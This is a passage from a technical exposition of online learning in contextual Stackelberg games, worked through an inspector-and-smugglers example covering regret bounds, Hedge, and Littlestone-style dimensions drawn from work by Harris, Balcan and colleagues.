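She learns quickly, because the interval that contains the cutoff halves every night. After ten nights it is less than 0.001 wide, and she could name the right type for more than 99.9% of possible contexts. The adversary picks the eleventh context from the rest. She also knows the type for each context she has already seen, but the adversary never repeats one.

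To keep this up, the adversary has to control both sequences. If the contexts were random, they would rarely fall in such a narrow interval, and if the types were independent random draws, they could not follow a hidden cutoff. He also has to place the contexts extremely precisely, since the interval is less than a billionth wide after 30 nights. *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries* (2011) shows that random disturbances of the points, even exponentially small in T, make thresholds learnable.

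### Is the benchmark too strong?

One might object that the leader fails only because the theorem compares her with an unreasonable benchmark. When no context recurs, the best unrestricted policy does as well as an inspector who knows every type in advance, and nobody can expect to match that. For example, an adversary could number the nights, use the number as the context, and toss a coin each night to choose the type. The contexts would then reveal nothing about the types, yet the inspector's regret against the best unrestricted policy would again be at least T/4.

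In bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees only the result of her choice, the corresponding benchmark is the best action in each round separately. In his textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Slivkins calls this benchmark "too hard" in the worst case without further assumptions. Harris and colleagues accept this point, writing that linear regret is not necessarily surprising when the best policy may be arbitrarily complex, so they also prove the theorem for threshold policies.

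Threshold policies are a far weaker benchmark. Over 1,000 nights with different contexts, there are 2^1000 ways to play 3/4 on some nights and 1/4 on the others, but only 1,001 of them play 3/4 above a cutoff and 1/4 below it. If the contexts are the numbers of the nights and the types are coin tosses, the best of these 1,001 policies has an expected total loss of about 488, so an inspector who always plays 1/2 has an expected regret of about 12. In the bisection example, her regret against the same class of policies is 250, because the adversary chooses the contexts so that some threshold fits every coin toss.

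The inspector's regret is linear because she doesn't know where the coming contexts will fall, not because the benchmark has 1,001 possibilities. Suppose she received a list of all 1,000 contexts before the first night. Harris and colleagues note that algorithms for similar problems often assume such a list, which is called the transductive setting. She could then write down the 1,001 patterns and run Hedge on them, with a regret of at most √(2 × 1,000 × ln 1,001), or about 118. Over a million nights, the corresponding bound is about 5,300, while the bisection adversary can force a regret of 250,000 if she has no list.

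One could still choose a weaker benchmark, as *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) does for ordinary prediction problems. In the inspection game, one could judge each policy by its worst loss when every context may shift by up to 0.001. From the eleventh night on, all the contexts in the bisection example lie within 0.001 of one another. A policy judged this way could then do no better than a fixed commitment, which the inspector can match with Hedge. Her regret is then small, but she still loses about 1/2 a night, whereas an inspector who knew the cutoff would lose 1/4.

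### When there are only a few contexts

The adversary in the proof needs a new context every night. If the contexts come from a small finite set Z, such as dry and wet, they must recur, and the leader can run a separate copy of Hedge for each one. Each night she uses and updates only the copy for that night's context. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, analyse the same idea for bandits.

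Let T_z be the number of rounds with context z, so the T_z sum to T. An unrestricted policy can choose its commitment for each context separately, so the best policy uses the best fixed commitment for each context. The leader's total regret is therefore the sum of the copies' regrets. By the earlier bound for Hedge, the copy for context z has regret at most C√T_z, where C = √(2 ln M) and M is the length of the longest list of candidates for any context.

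The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that (Σ a_z b_z)² ≤ (Σ a_z²)(Σ b_z²) for any real numbers a_z and b_z. Setting a_z = 1 and b_z = √T_z gives

(Σ √T_z)² ≤ |Z| · Σ T_z = |Z|T,

where |Z| is the number of contexts. The total regret is therefore at most

C Σ √T_z ≤ C√(|Z|T).

The last inequality holds with equality when every context appears equally often, so the bound is largest in that case. For a fixed set Z, the regret grows only with √T, even if an adversary chooses the order of the contexts and all the types.

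The leader does not need to know how often each context will appear. She can give every copy the same learning rate η. Adding up the earlier bounds of (ln M)/η + ηT_z/2 for the copies gives

|Z|(ln M)/η + ηT/2,

and η = √(2|Z| ln M / T) brings this down to √(2|Z|T ln M), which equals C√(|Z|T).

In the earlier weather example, type 1 came on dry nights and type 2 on wet ones. With two contexts and two candidates, the inspector's regret over 10,000 nights is at most about 167. The best policy loses 2,500, so she loses at most about 2,667, compared with 5,000 for the best fixed commitment.

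No algorithm can improve on √(|Z|T) by more than a constant factor in the inspection game. Suppose each context appears equally often and a fair coin decides every type. The inspector then loses at least 1/2 a night on average. The best policy in hindsight prepares for the type that was more common under each context. This lowers the loss by about 0.2√T_z for a context that appears on T_z nights, or about 0.2√(|Z|T) in total. With 100 contexts and 10,000 nights, her expected regret is at least about 200, while the guarantee for separate copies of Hedge is about 1,180. More generally, *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves that the best achievable regret for predicting one of two labels is of order √(dT), where d is the Littlestone dimension. If a policy may assign either label to each context in Z, d equals |Z|.

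The guarantee is useful only if contexts recur often. An inspector who always plays 1/2 has regret at most T/4, and √(2|Z|T ln 2) is smaller only if there are more than about 22 nights per context. Ten yes-or-no facts about each night make 1,024 possible contexts, so she would need about 22,700 nights, or 62 years. With separate copies of Hedge, nothing she learns under one context helps her under another, however similar they are. Restricting the policies can make a large difference. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) gives the Littlestone dimension of thresholds on n points as log₂ n, or 10 for 1,024 points.

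## What becomes possible when either types or contexts are random

The adversary in the previous section chose both the contexts and the types. If he chooses only one of these sequences and the other is random, the leader can learn. Harris and colleagues gave an algorithm for each case. Both require her to learn the follower's type after every round, and both keep her regret to order √T, up to a logarithmic factor and factors that depend on the number of types. Part of this improvement comes from the benchmark, which is weaker than before in both cases.

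In the inspection game, the context has so far mattered only as a clue to the type. Neither result allows such clues, so the context needs another role. Suppose an uncaught attack on A now costs the inspector v instead of 1, where v lies between 1/2 and 1 and depends on the night's cargo. Both players see v before the round. The smugglers' payoffs stay the same, so they switch sites at the same values of p as before, and the inspector still needs to compare only p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. If a share q of the smugglers are of type 1, her expected loss at these two values and everywhere between them is

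qv(1−p) + (1−q)p.

Moving from 1/4 to 3/4 lowers this loss if qv is greater than 1−q. So her best policy is to play 3/4 when v is above (1−q)/q and 1/4 when v is below it. At q = 0.6, the cutoff is 2/3.

This policy, like the best policy in the impossibility proof, has a cutoff she doesn't know. But the cutoff now depends only on q, so every smuggler she meets helps her locate it, whatever v was that night.

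### Random types: count them and respond

In the first case, each follower's type is drawn independently from the same distribution, which the leader doesn't know, and the adversary picks the contexts. When picking each context, the adversary may know the distribution and all earlier types, but not the current follower's type.

1. She sees the context and lists the candidate commitments for it, which are the corners of tonight's best-response regions or points very close to them.
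2. She estimates the frequency of each type by its share of the followers so far. In the first round she assumes that all K types are equally common.
3. She plays the candidate that would have the lowest expected loss tonight if her estimates were correct.
4. She learns the follower's type and updates her estimates.

This rule is follow the leader, which failed against an adversary who alternates the types. It works here because the adversary no longer controls the types. The leader also never has to experiment, since she learns the type whatever she plays.

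Harris and colleagues bound her regret by the total variation distance between the true and the estimated distribution of types. If qᵢ is the true frequency of type i and q̂ᵢ is her estimate, this distance is

TV = ½ Σ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|.

For example, if the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4 and she estimates 0.55 and 0.45, the distance is 0.05.

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1. For any fixed commitment, each type responds the same way whether or not the leader's estimates are right. Only the weights on the types differ, so her estimate of the commitment's expected loss is off by at most TV. She may underestimate the loss of the commitment she plays by up to TV and overestimate the loss of the best one by up to TV. Since she plays the commitment with the lowest estimated loss, her expected loss is at most 2·TV higher than the best commitment's. (Harris and colleagues use 4·TV, which changes only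 the constant.) The jumps in her loss don't affect this bound, because the argument doesn't require nearby commitments to have similar losses.

The bound also holds for every context at once, which limits the damage the adversary can do. In the cargo example, an estimate of 0.55 puts the inspector's cutoff at 0.82 instead of 0.67. If the adversary exploits this by choosing v = 0.8, the inspector plays 1/4 when she should play 3/4, but she loses only 0.04 because the two commitments are almost equally good at that value of v.

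It remains to add up the errors. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its mean. After t rounds, it puts each estimated frequency within the order of √(log T / t) of the true one, with high probability. Adding this up over K types gives a distance of order K√(log T / t). Since the sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, the total regret is of order

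K√(T log T).

This calculation overestimates the regret, because the estimates for rare types have smaller errors. The expected error in q̂ᵢ is at most √(qᵢ/t), and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum of √qᵢ over all types is at most √K. The expected distance is therefore at most ½√(K/t), and the total regret is at most about 2√(KT). Personnat and colleagues use a bound of this order for the game without contexts. It also holds for games with contexts, because the errors in the frequencies do not depend on the contexts.

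### The inspector's regret at q = 0.6

Suppose first that v = 1 every night, which is the original game. The inspector plays 3/4 if she has seen more smugglers of type 1 and 1/4 if she has seen more of type 2. At q = 0.6 these commitments lose 0.45 and 0.55 a night, so the wrong choice loses her an extra 0.1 a night.

She can choose wrongly after t nights only if at most half of the smugglers so far were of type 1, when the expected share is 0.6. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−2t × 0.1²) = e^(−0.02t). Her total expected regret is then at most

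0.1 × (1 + e^(−0.02) + e^(−0.04) + …) = 0.1 / (1 − e^(−0.02)) ≈ 5,

however many nights she plays. The exact figure is lower still. If she tosses a coin whenever the counts are equal, she prepares for the wrong type on 12.5 nights on average and loses 1.25 in total.

The square root of T reappears in the regret when q is close to 1/2, as in the earlier example of types that appear 51% and 49% of the time. Let g be the distance between q and 1/2, which is also the regret from a wrong choice. She needs on the order of 1/g² nights to learn which type is more common, and her expected regret in the long run is 1/(8g). For any fixed q, the regret therefore stops growing. But the worst value of g shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a regret bound that holds for every q has to grow with √T.

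*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2018) proves that the same pattern holds for any finite list of M options with random losses. If the best option beats every other by at least Δ on average, regret can stay on the order of log(M)/Δ however many rounds T are played, and no algorithm can improve on this order in general. When Δ is as small as √(log M / T), this becomes the familiar √(T log M).

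An adversary who controls v can make regret grow like the square root of the number of nights again, even at q = 0.6. Each night he places v between the true cutoff and the inspector's current estimate of it, as close to her estimate as he can, so she always chooses wrongly. Each mistake adds about 0.8 times the error in her estimate of q to her regret, and after t nights that error has shrunk like 1/√t. Over 10,000 nights her expected regret is about 65.

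### A second bound that needs a correction

Harris and colleagues also give a bound of order n√(T log T), where n is the number of follower actions. This bound would be better for a game with many types and few sites. For each commitment, the leader estimates how likely tonight's follower is to attack each site, rather than how common each type is. Her estimate is the share of earlier followers who would have attacked that site under tonight's context and that commitment. The total variation distance is then between two distributions over n sites instead of K types.

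After the first round, the two estimators always recommend the same commitment, because both in effect compute the average loss each candidate would have in the current round against all the followers so far. The leader therefore doesn't have to choose between them, and if both bounds held, she would get the smaller one.

However, the proof of the second bound has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a commitment chosen before the leader sees the data, but she chooses hers because it did well in the data, so its estimated loss tends to be too low. The first bound does not have this problem, because accurate type frequencies make the loss estimates accurate for all commitments at once.

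The second bound can fail when there are many types. Suppose the follower has two actions, and the leader loses 1 whenever he takes the second. The types come in K/2 pairs, and the leader has two actions for each pair. One type in the pair takes his first action if she plays the first of these more often than the second, and the other type does so if she plays it less often. She can therefore get only one type in each pair to take his first action. If the two types are almost equally common, she has to learn separately for each pair which one is more common, from about 2T/K rounds of data. Her regret is then on the order of √(T/K) for each pair and √(KT) in total. With 100 pairs it is about ten times as large as with one pair, although n is 2 in both cases.

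A bound that hardly grows with K has to depend on the number of leader actions, m. The earlier bound by Personnat and colleagues, for the game without contexts, also depends on m. They prove this earlier bound by counting the nonempty best-response regions, of which there are at most on the order of (Kn²)^m, and showing that the estimated losses are accurate in all of them at once.

### Random contexts: Hedge over mixtures of types

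In the second case, the contexts are independent draws from one distribution that the leader doesn't know, and an adversary picks the types. When he picks the type for a round, he may know the distribution and all the earlier contexts, but not that round's context.

Past frequencies no longer reliably predict the next type, so the leader needs an algorithm such as Hedge that works for any sequence of types. She also has to match a policy rather than a single commitment, and there are far too many policies to list. For the 2^1000 policies in the earlier example with 1,000 contexts, Hedge's regret bound would be about 1,180, which is more than she could lose in 1,000 rounds.

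Harris and colleagues show that she can ignore almost all of them. Fix a policy π, and let ℓᵢ(π) be its expected loss against type i, averaged over the distribution of contexts. Because the adversary picks tonight's type without seeing tonight's context, a follower of type i costs the policy ℓᵢ(π) on average, whichever night he comes. If Nᵢ followers of type i come in total, the policy's expected total loss is

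Σ Nᵢ ℓᵢ(π).

This sum depends only on the K counts, not on the order of the types. The policy that minimises it uses, under each context, the best commitment against a follower drawn from the mixture with weights Nᵢ/T. So the best policy always belongs to a family described by K weights, however many contexts there are. In the cargo example, a weight of w on type 1 gives the policy with cutoff (1−w)/w, so the inspector can ignore policies that switch back and forth between 1/4 and 3/4 as v rises.

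Harris and colleagues use every set of weights that are multiples of 1/T and add up to 1. The leader runs Hedge on the corresponding policies. Each round, she draws a policy and plays the commitment it prescribes for that round's context.

She needs to know T to set up the grid, but she doesn't need to estimate the distribution of contexts. For two types and 10,000 nights there are 10,001 policies, and the earlier bound for Hedge limits regret to about 430. With K types, the grid has at most on the order of T^K policies, whose logarithm is K log T, so Hedge adds regret of order √(KT log T). For 5 types and 10,000 rounds there are about 4 × 10^14 policies, and the bound is about 820.

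### Why an adaptive adversary adds an error

If the adversary fixes the types in advance, the counts Nᵢ are whole numbers, so the weights Nᵢ/T lie exactly on the grid. The leader therefore loses nothing by restricting herself to the grid.

An adaptive adversary can choose types based on earlier contexts, which are random, so the counts become random too. The expected loss of a policy then depends on the expected counts, which need not be whole numbers. Suppose v is above 0.75 on half of all nights. The adversary could send type 1 on the last night if v was above 0.75 on the first night, and type 2 otherwise. If the rest of the sequence is fixed, the expected number of smugglers of type 1 ends in .5 and falls between two grid points.

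Rounding the expected counts to whole numbers changes each of them by less than 1. With losses between 0 and 1, this changes the expected total loss of any policy by at most K. The change may make the best policy look worse and the grid policy look better, so using the grid costs at most 2K. The full bound is therefore of order

√(KT log T) + K.

This error did not arise in the earlier game without contexts, because the leader could list every commitment she needed, up to the small adjustment for ties, without knowing anything about the counts.

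### One algorithm for both cases

Both algorithms play the best commitment for the current context against a mixture of types. The first uses the observed type frequencies as the mixture, and the second draws the mixture with Hedge.

The second algorithm also works in the first setting. Hedge's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses, so the contexts need not be random. If the types are random, the benchmark is the best policy for their true frequencies, and some point on the grid is within 1/T of every one of those frequencies. Using that point instead adds at most 2K to the regret over the whole game. A leader who expects one of the two sequences to be random, but doesn't know which, can therefore use the second algorithm and get a bound of the same order either way.

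This protection increases regret when the problem is easy. At q = 0.6 and v = 1, Hedge with the two candidates 1/4 and 3/4 and the fixed learning rate for 10,000 nights has an expected regret of about 59, compared with 1.25 for the inspector who simply counts. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that Hedge with a fixed learning rate has regret on the order of √(T log M) even in such easy cases. A rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t avoids this and keeps the worst-case guarantee.

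Another way to combine the two is to use the imaginary followers of Daskalakis and Syrgkanis. If the adversary fixes the types in advance and the contexts are random, each policy's expected loss is again linear in the counts. Their proof then still applies, with the same bound of 2√(KT), and the leader needs no list of policies.

Computing tonight's commitment can still be hard. Because there may be infinitely many contexts, the leader can list the candidates only after seeing tonight's context, and the list can be exponentially long. Balcan, Bernasconi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly-Optimal Bandit Learning in Stackelberg Games with Side Information*, point out cases in which it is shorter. For example, types whose payoffs coincide under tonight's context count as one type, and the leader can drop any action that is never better for her than another. They also use the same grid of weights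 in algorithms for bidding in auctions and for persuasion, where the learner sees less than the type.

### What the simulations test

Harris and colleagues compared their two algorithms with the 2015 algorithm of Balcan, Blum and colleagues, which ignores the context. Their simulated games had five follower types, three actions for each player and contexts made up of three numbers. Payoffs were linear in the context, with random coefficients between −1 and 1. They ran three versions, five times each:

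- Random types, with one context for the first quarter of the rounds, another for the second quarter, and so on.
- Random contexts, with the five types taking turns in a fixed order.
- Random contexts and random types.

The two new algorithms earned similar rewards in all three versions, and both did much better than the older one. This is good evidence that ignoring the context lowers the leader's reward when the context affects payoffs. It is much weaker evidence about learning, because the five types were equally common in every version. The first algorithm starts by assuming exactly that, so its initial estimate was already correct, and a leader who never updated it would have done at least as well.

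The simulations also did not include a real adversary. The types took turns, so their order was not random, but nobody chose it to hurt the leader. With random payoffs, one commitment is usually clearly the best against an equal mixture of types, so it soon stops mattering that one type has appeared one more time than another.

Harris and colleagues say it would be interesting to find games in which the first algorithm does badly against types that are not random. The original inspection game is one, because follow the leader fails there when an adversary alternates the types. They also suggest looking for games in which the second algorithm does badly against contexts that are not random. No such game exists if the types are still random, because the algorithm's guarantee also covers that case.

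### The benchmark changes with the adversary

The impossibility theorem uses the best policy in hindsight as its benchmark, while the two positive results use the best policy on average over whichever sequence is random, the types or the contexts.

| Contexts | Types | Knowledge used to choose the best policy | Leader's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial | adversarial | every context and every type | order T |
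| adversarial | random | every context and the type frequencies | order K√(T log T) |
| random | adversarial | the distribution of contexts and every type | order √(KT log T) + K |

The difference between the two benchmarks can be very large. Suppose that v = 1, that 60% of smugglers are of type 1 on average, and that the context includes the number of the night, so no context recurs. The best policy in hindsight prepares for the right type every night and loses 2,500 over 10,000 nights. The best policy for the true frequencies always plays 3/4 and loses 4,500 on average. An inspector who knew q from the start would also play 3/4 every night, so her expected regret would be 2,000 against the best policy in hindsight and zero against the best policy for the true frequencies. No algorithm could have lower expected regret against the best policy in hindsight, because nobody can predict an independent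 draw.

The same thing happens in the second setting when the random contexts never repeat, because the best policy in hindsight could match each night's context to that night's type by coincidence. The new benchmark rules this out by averaging over the contexts.

Restricting the benchmark to simple policies does not always avoid the problem. An adaptive adversary in the random-types setting can play exactly as in the bisection example, because the types there were coin tosses and each context depended only on earlier tosses. An inspector who always plays 1/2 then still has regret T/4 against the best cutoff in hindsight, but zero regret against the new benchmark, because no commitment loses less than 1/2 on average against a fair coin. The positive result does not reduce her losses against this adversary and only removes the comparison with a policy that nobody could have found in time.

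Harris and colleagues define the benchmark as the optimal policy given the contexts and the distribution of types. If an adaptive adversary chooses contexts in reaction to earlier types, the contexts can reveal those types, and the leader would again have linear regret against a policy chosen with that information. Their proof works if the benchmark policy instead plays, under each context, the best commitment for the true type frequencies.

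Random types help against a non-adaptive adversary, who must fix all the contexts before the types are drawn, even if the benchmark stays the same. The best threshold policy then gains only a little by luck, as in the earlier example with numbered nights.

### The context must not predict the type

Both settings rely on tonight's context carrying no information about tonight's type beyond what the history already provides. This holds in the first setting because the type is drawn independently, and in the second because the context is drawn independently and the adversary picks the type without seeing it.

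Random types and contexts therefore don't guarantee low regret. Suppose a fair coin decides the weather each night in the earlier example where type 1 came on dry nights and type 2 on wet ones, with v = 1 throughout. The contexts are then independent draws from one distribution, and so are the types. But the first algorithm learns only that each type comes about half the time, and it ignores the weather when choosing its commitment. The second also ignores the weather, because the weather doesn't affect payoffs and so no policy on its grid depends on it. Both lose about 1/2 a night, while the policy that prepares for the right type loses 1/4, so their regret against it is linear.

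Both proofs fail here because they assume that a follower of type i is equally likely to come under any context, but type 1 never comes on a wet night. The problem is still easy, since running separate copies of Hedge for dry and wet nights solves it.

This is a serious restriction in practice. Harris and colleagues motivate contexts partly as clues, such as tyre tracks that indicate which animals poachers are after. But they acknowledge that in both settings with positive results, the leader cannot use the context to learn about the follower's type, although the context can still affect the payoffs. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games*, Balcan, Fragkia and Harris (2025) study the excluded case, in which an unknown rule determines the type from the context.

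## Learning when the context predicts the follower's type

In the weather example, type 1 comes on dry nights and type 2 on wet ones. An inspector who assumes that the weather determines the type can do much better than either algorithm of Harris and colleagues. She plays 1/2 on the first dry night and the first wet night, each time losing 1/4 more than she would with the right commitment. After that she knows which type to expect, so her total regret is 1/2 however long she plays.

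Balcan, Fragkia and Harris call games of this kind structured Stackelberg games. They assume that a fixed rule assigns a type to every context. The leader doesn't know the rule, but she knows a class of rules that contains it. An adversary can choose any rule in the class and any sequence of contexts. After each round, the leader learns the follower's type. Her benchmark is the policy that always plays the best commitment against the follower's actual type, and no policy can do better, even in hindsight.

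Whether the leader can learn depends on the class of functions that may map contexts to follower types. She cannot guarantee low regret when the class consists of cutoffs on the real numbers, because the bisection adversary can use them to force linear regret.

### Counting wrong predictions

Suppose the leader predicts the follower's type each round and plays the best commitment against that type. She has regret only when a prediction is wrong, so the number of wrong predictions an adversary can force limits her regret.

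We can answer this question with a mistake tree, in which each node holds a context and has two branches labeled with different types. Every path from the top to the bottom must fit some rule in the class. The adversary starts at the top and shows the leader the context there. Whatever she predicts, at least one branch has a different label, so he sends a follower of that type and moves down that branch, forcing one mistake at every level. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. When there are two types, this definition agrees with the earlier one.

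The Standard Optimal Algorithm limits the leader's mistakes to this number. She keeps every rule that fits the types she has seen so far. When a context arrives, she groups these rules by the type they assign to it and predicts the type whose group has the highest Littlestone dimension.

Suppose the remaining rules have dimension d. Two groups cannot both have dimension d, because the adversary could then join their trees under tonight's context and get a tree of depth d + 1. So if her prediction is wrong, the surviving rules have dimension at most d − 1. Each mistake lowers the dimension by at least 1, so her total number of mistakes is at most the dimension of the whole class.

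### A cutoff on a 32-bit number

The bisection adversary needs contexts of unlimited precision. Suppose instead that the context is a single 32-bit number, which has 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values. The follower is type 1 if the number is at or above a cutoff, and the cutoff is one of these values.

The inspector can predict whichever type most of the remaining cutoffs assign to tonight's number. Every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so after 32 mistakes only the true cutoff is left. She loses 1/2 each time she prepares for the wrong type, so her total regret is at most 16, however many nights she plays. With unlimited precision, the adversary could force a regret of 2,500 over 10,000 nights.

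Doubling the precision to 64 bits only raises the bound to 32. Restricting the rule to cutoffs matters at least as much as limiting the precision. If the rule could assign either type to each of the 2^32 numbers separately, the Littlestone dimension would be 4.3 billion, and the adversary could force a mistake every night for longer than any real game would last.

### When wrong predictions cost nothing

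The Littlestone dimension can greatly exaggerate the leader's difficulty. Suppose a third type of smuggler has a = 6 and b = 2. He values both sites twice as much as type 1 does, so he also switches from A to B at p = 3/4. If a hidden cutoff on the real numbers decides whether type 1 or type 3 appears, the inspector can never predict the type reliably. But she can have no regret by playing 3/4 every night.

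Balcan and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the best commitment depends on the context. In their example, the context consists of a bit and a number s between 0 and 1, and there are four types:

- Type 1 always takes his first action, and type 2 always takes his second.
- Type 3 takes his first action when the bit is 0 and his second when it is 1.
- Type 4 does the opposite of type 3.

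Type 1 comes when s is below one hidden cutoff, and type 2 comes when s is above another. Between the cutoffs, the bit and s together determine whether type 3 or type 4 comes, so that the follower always takes his first action if s is below 1/2 and his second if s is above it. The leader wants to play her first action in the first case and her second in the other, so she only has to check whether s is below 1/2. The hidden cutoffs make the Littlestone dimension infinite, but she doesn't need to find them.

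### The Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension

To measure the leader's real difficulty, Balcan and colleagues use a tree that adds up regret instead of mistakes. A node can now have a branch for any number of types, and it carries a weight ρ. At the bottom of the tree, the weight is 0. At any other node, with context z, it is

ρ = min over x of max over j of [r(z, x, j) + ρⱼ].

Here x is the leader's commitment, j is a type on one of the node's branches, r(z, x, j) is her regret from playing x against that type, and ρⱼ is the weight at the end of the branch. A node's weight is the total regret the adversary can force from that node onwards. The Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension of the class is the supremum of the root's weight over all such trees.

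In a version from August 2025, the branches of the tree were optimal commitments. The current version labels them with types and accounts for the leader's payoffs through the weights, so a mistake that lowers her payoff only slightly adds little to the dimension.

In the inspection game, the regret from a commitment p between 1/4 and 3/4 is 3/4 − p against type 1 and p − 1/4 against type 2. If both branches of a node have the same weight, the inspector's best commitment is 1/2. Its regret is 1/4 against either type, so the node's weight is 1/4 more than that of each branch. With a 32-bit cutoff, the adversary can halve the set of remaining cutoffs 32 times, and uneven splits don't help him. The dimension is therefore 32 × 1/4 = 8, half the bound from counting mistakes.

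The leader can achieve this with the following algorithm.

1. She sees the context and lists the types that the remaining rules assign to it.
2. For each of these types j, she computes Dⱼ, the Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension of the rules that would remain if type j came.
3. She plays the commitment x that makes the largest value of r(z, x, j) + Dⱼ as small as possible.
4. She learns the type and discards every rule that assigned a different one.

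Suppose 1,024 cutoffs remain, so the dimension is 2.5, and 768 of them assign type 1 to tonight's number. The dimension falls to 2.375 if type 1 comes and to 2 if type 2 comes. The inspector plays p = 11/16, so her regret is 1/16 against type 1 and 7/16 against type 2. In both cases, tonight's regret and the remaining dimension add up to 2.4375. She accepts a larger regret against type 2 because his arrival would eliminate three quarters of the cutoffs.

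The general proof uses the same accounting. Let D be the dimension before the round. The leader can always keep r(z, x, j) + Dⱼ at or below D, because otherwise the adversary could build a tree with this round's context at the top and a weight above D. Her regret in the round is therefore at most D − Dⱼ, the amount by which the dimension falls, so her total regret is at most the dimension of the whole class.

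No deterministic algorithm can guarantee less regret. At every node, for any commitment the leader plays, there is a type for which her regret plus the next node's weight is at least ρ. The adversary sends that type and moves down the branch, so her total regret is at least the weight at the top. "Deterministic" means that she doesn't choose among commitments at random, although each commitment can be a mixed strategy. In the cutoff example, choosing at random wouldn't help her, because the earlier adversary, who chooses each type by a fair coin toss, can still force an expected regret of 8 over 32 nights.

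With payoffs between 0 and 1, the new dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, and it can be smaller even if every type matters. Balcan and colleagues give an example with n contexts and n types, in which the rule assigns a different type to each context. Every type has one action that he always takes, and the leader earns 1 if she matches it. An adversary can force n − 1 wrong predictions. But when j types are still possible, she can divide her probability equally among their actions, which gives a regret of only 1 − 1/j. Her total regret is at most

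n − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n),

or about 7.1 for n = 10, compared with nine wrong predictions.

The Standard Optimal Algorithm can also base its predictions on differences that don't matter to the leader. In another example from the paper, with three types and four contexts, the leader's best commitment in the first context is the same against types 1 and 2 but different against type 3. The algorithm predicts type 3 because the rules that assign type 3 to this context disagree more about later contexts, even though none of those disagreements affects what the leader should play. The adversary can thus make her lose 2 in two rounds, while the optimal algorithm's total regret never exceeds 3/4.

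An infinite Stackelberg-Littlestone dimension rules out a constant bound on regret, but regret can still be sublinear. For example, suppose the contexts are numbered, the rule can assign either of two types to each one, and the wrong commitment in context t adds 1/t to the leader's regret. The regret then grows without limit, but only like log T.

### Computing predictions quickly

To run the optimal algorithm, the leader must compute the dimension of many subclasses every round, which may be impractical. Balcan and colleagues suggest a simpler method for classes with a fast prediction algorithm. The leader predicts the follower's type, then uses linear programming to find the best commitment against that type. Her regret may be higher than necessary, but it is at most the number of wrong predictions times the regret each one causes.

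They apply this to decision lists, which are rules such as "if it is raining, type 2; otherwise, if the ship is foreign, type 1; otherwise, type 2". The learner starts with every possible line of this form on one level. She predicts with a line that applies tonight, taken from the highest level that has one. After a mistake, she moves lines that gave the wrong type down a level. No line moves down more than L + 1 times, where L is the length of the true list. With F yes-or-no facts and K types, she therefore makes at most

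(L + 1)(2FK + 2)

mistakes.

With ten yes-or-no facts, separate copies of Hedge needed about 22,700 nights to give a useful guarantee. If the inspector knows the rule is a decision list with three conditions, she makes at most 168 mistakes, so her regret is at most 84.

### When no rule is exactly right

All these guarantees require some rule in the class to be right every time. Suppose a 32-bit cutoff predicts the smuggler's type on 99 nights in a hundred. On the first exception, the inspector may discard the best cutoff, and soon no cutoff fits all the nights. Learning theorists call the case where no rule is always right the agnostic case. The goal is then to do almost as well as the best rule in the class. Balcan and colleagues leave open what determines the lowest possible regret in the agnostic case for Stackelberg games.

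If the class contains M rules, the leader can still easily get a guarantee by running Hedge on M policies, one for each rule. Each policy plays the best commitment against the type its rule assigns. With 2^32 cutoffs and 10,000 nights, her regret against the best of these policies is at most about 666, which is much more than 8 but far less than 2,500.

For an infinite class with Littlestone dimension d, the leader can adapt a method that Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz developed for prediction. Each candidate is a copy of the Standard Optimal Algorithm with corrections fixed in advance for at most d rounds. The algorithm makes at most d mistakes on any sequence that follows a rule in the class, so for every rule, one of the corrected copies matches its predictions in every round. There are on the order of (KT)^d copies, so Hedge has regret of order √(dT log(KT)). The method also works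 in Stackelberg games because two policies that predict the same types play the same commitments. But the bound does not depend on the payoffs, so it is useless in the examples above where the Littlestone dimension is infinite and the leader has nothing to learn.

The benchmark also becomes less natural when rules make errors. In the earlier game, the inspector loses v from an uncaught attack on A. If v = 0.6 and a rule's prediction of type 1 is right 60% of the time, she loses 0.39 on average by playing 3/4, the best commitment against type 1, and 0.37 by playing 1/4. Here she needs to know how likely each type is, but the rule predicts only a single type.

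### Random pairs of contexts and types

An inspector who faces random contexts can learn even a cutoff of unlimited precision. Suppose the contexts are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and a hidden cutoff on the real numbers determines the type. After n nights, she is unsure about the next type only if the new context is closer to the cutoff than every earlier context on the same side, which happens with probability at most 2/(n + 1). She plays 1/2 on such nights, with a regret of 1/4, and knows the type on all others. Her expected regret over 10,000 nights is less than 5.

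The relevant measure of a class is now its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. For rules with two types, this is the largest number of contexts to which the class can assign types in every possible combination. Cutoffs have an infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension of only 1, because no cutoff assigns type 1 to the lower of two contexts and type 2 to the higher.

Balcan and colleagues extend this idea to games with more types and count only differences that matter to the leader. They fix a margin γ and ask how many past pairs of contexts and types she needs. With probability at least 1 − δ, her regret must exceed γ in no more than a share ε of future contexts. They prove that she needs at least on the order of

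(d₁ + log(1/δ))/ε

pairs. Here d₁ is the largest number of contexts that satisfy two conditions. Each context has two possible types such that every commitment has regret above γ against at least one of them, and the class allows every combination of these types across the contexts.

They also give an algorithm. The leader keeps the rules that fit all the past pairs and lists the types they assign to the new context. She then plays the commitment with the smallest worst-case regret over these types. This works with on the order of

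(d₂ log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

pairs, where d₂ is a second dimension that is at least as demanding.

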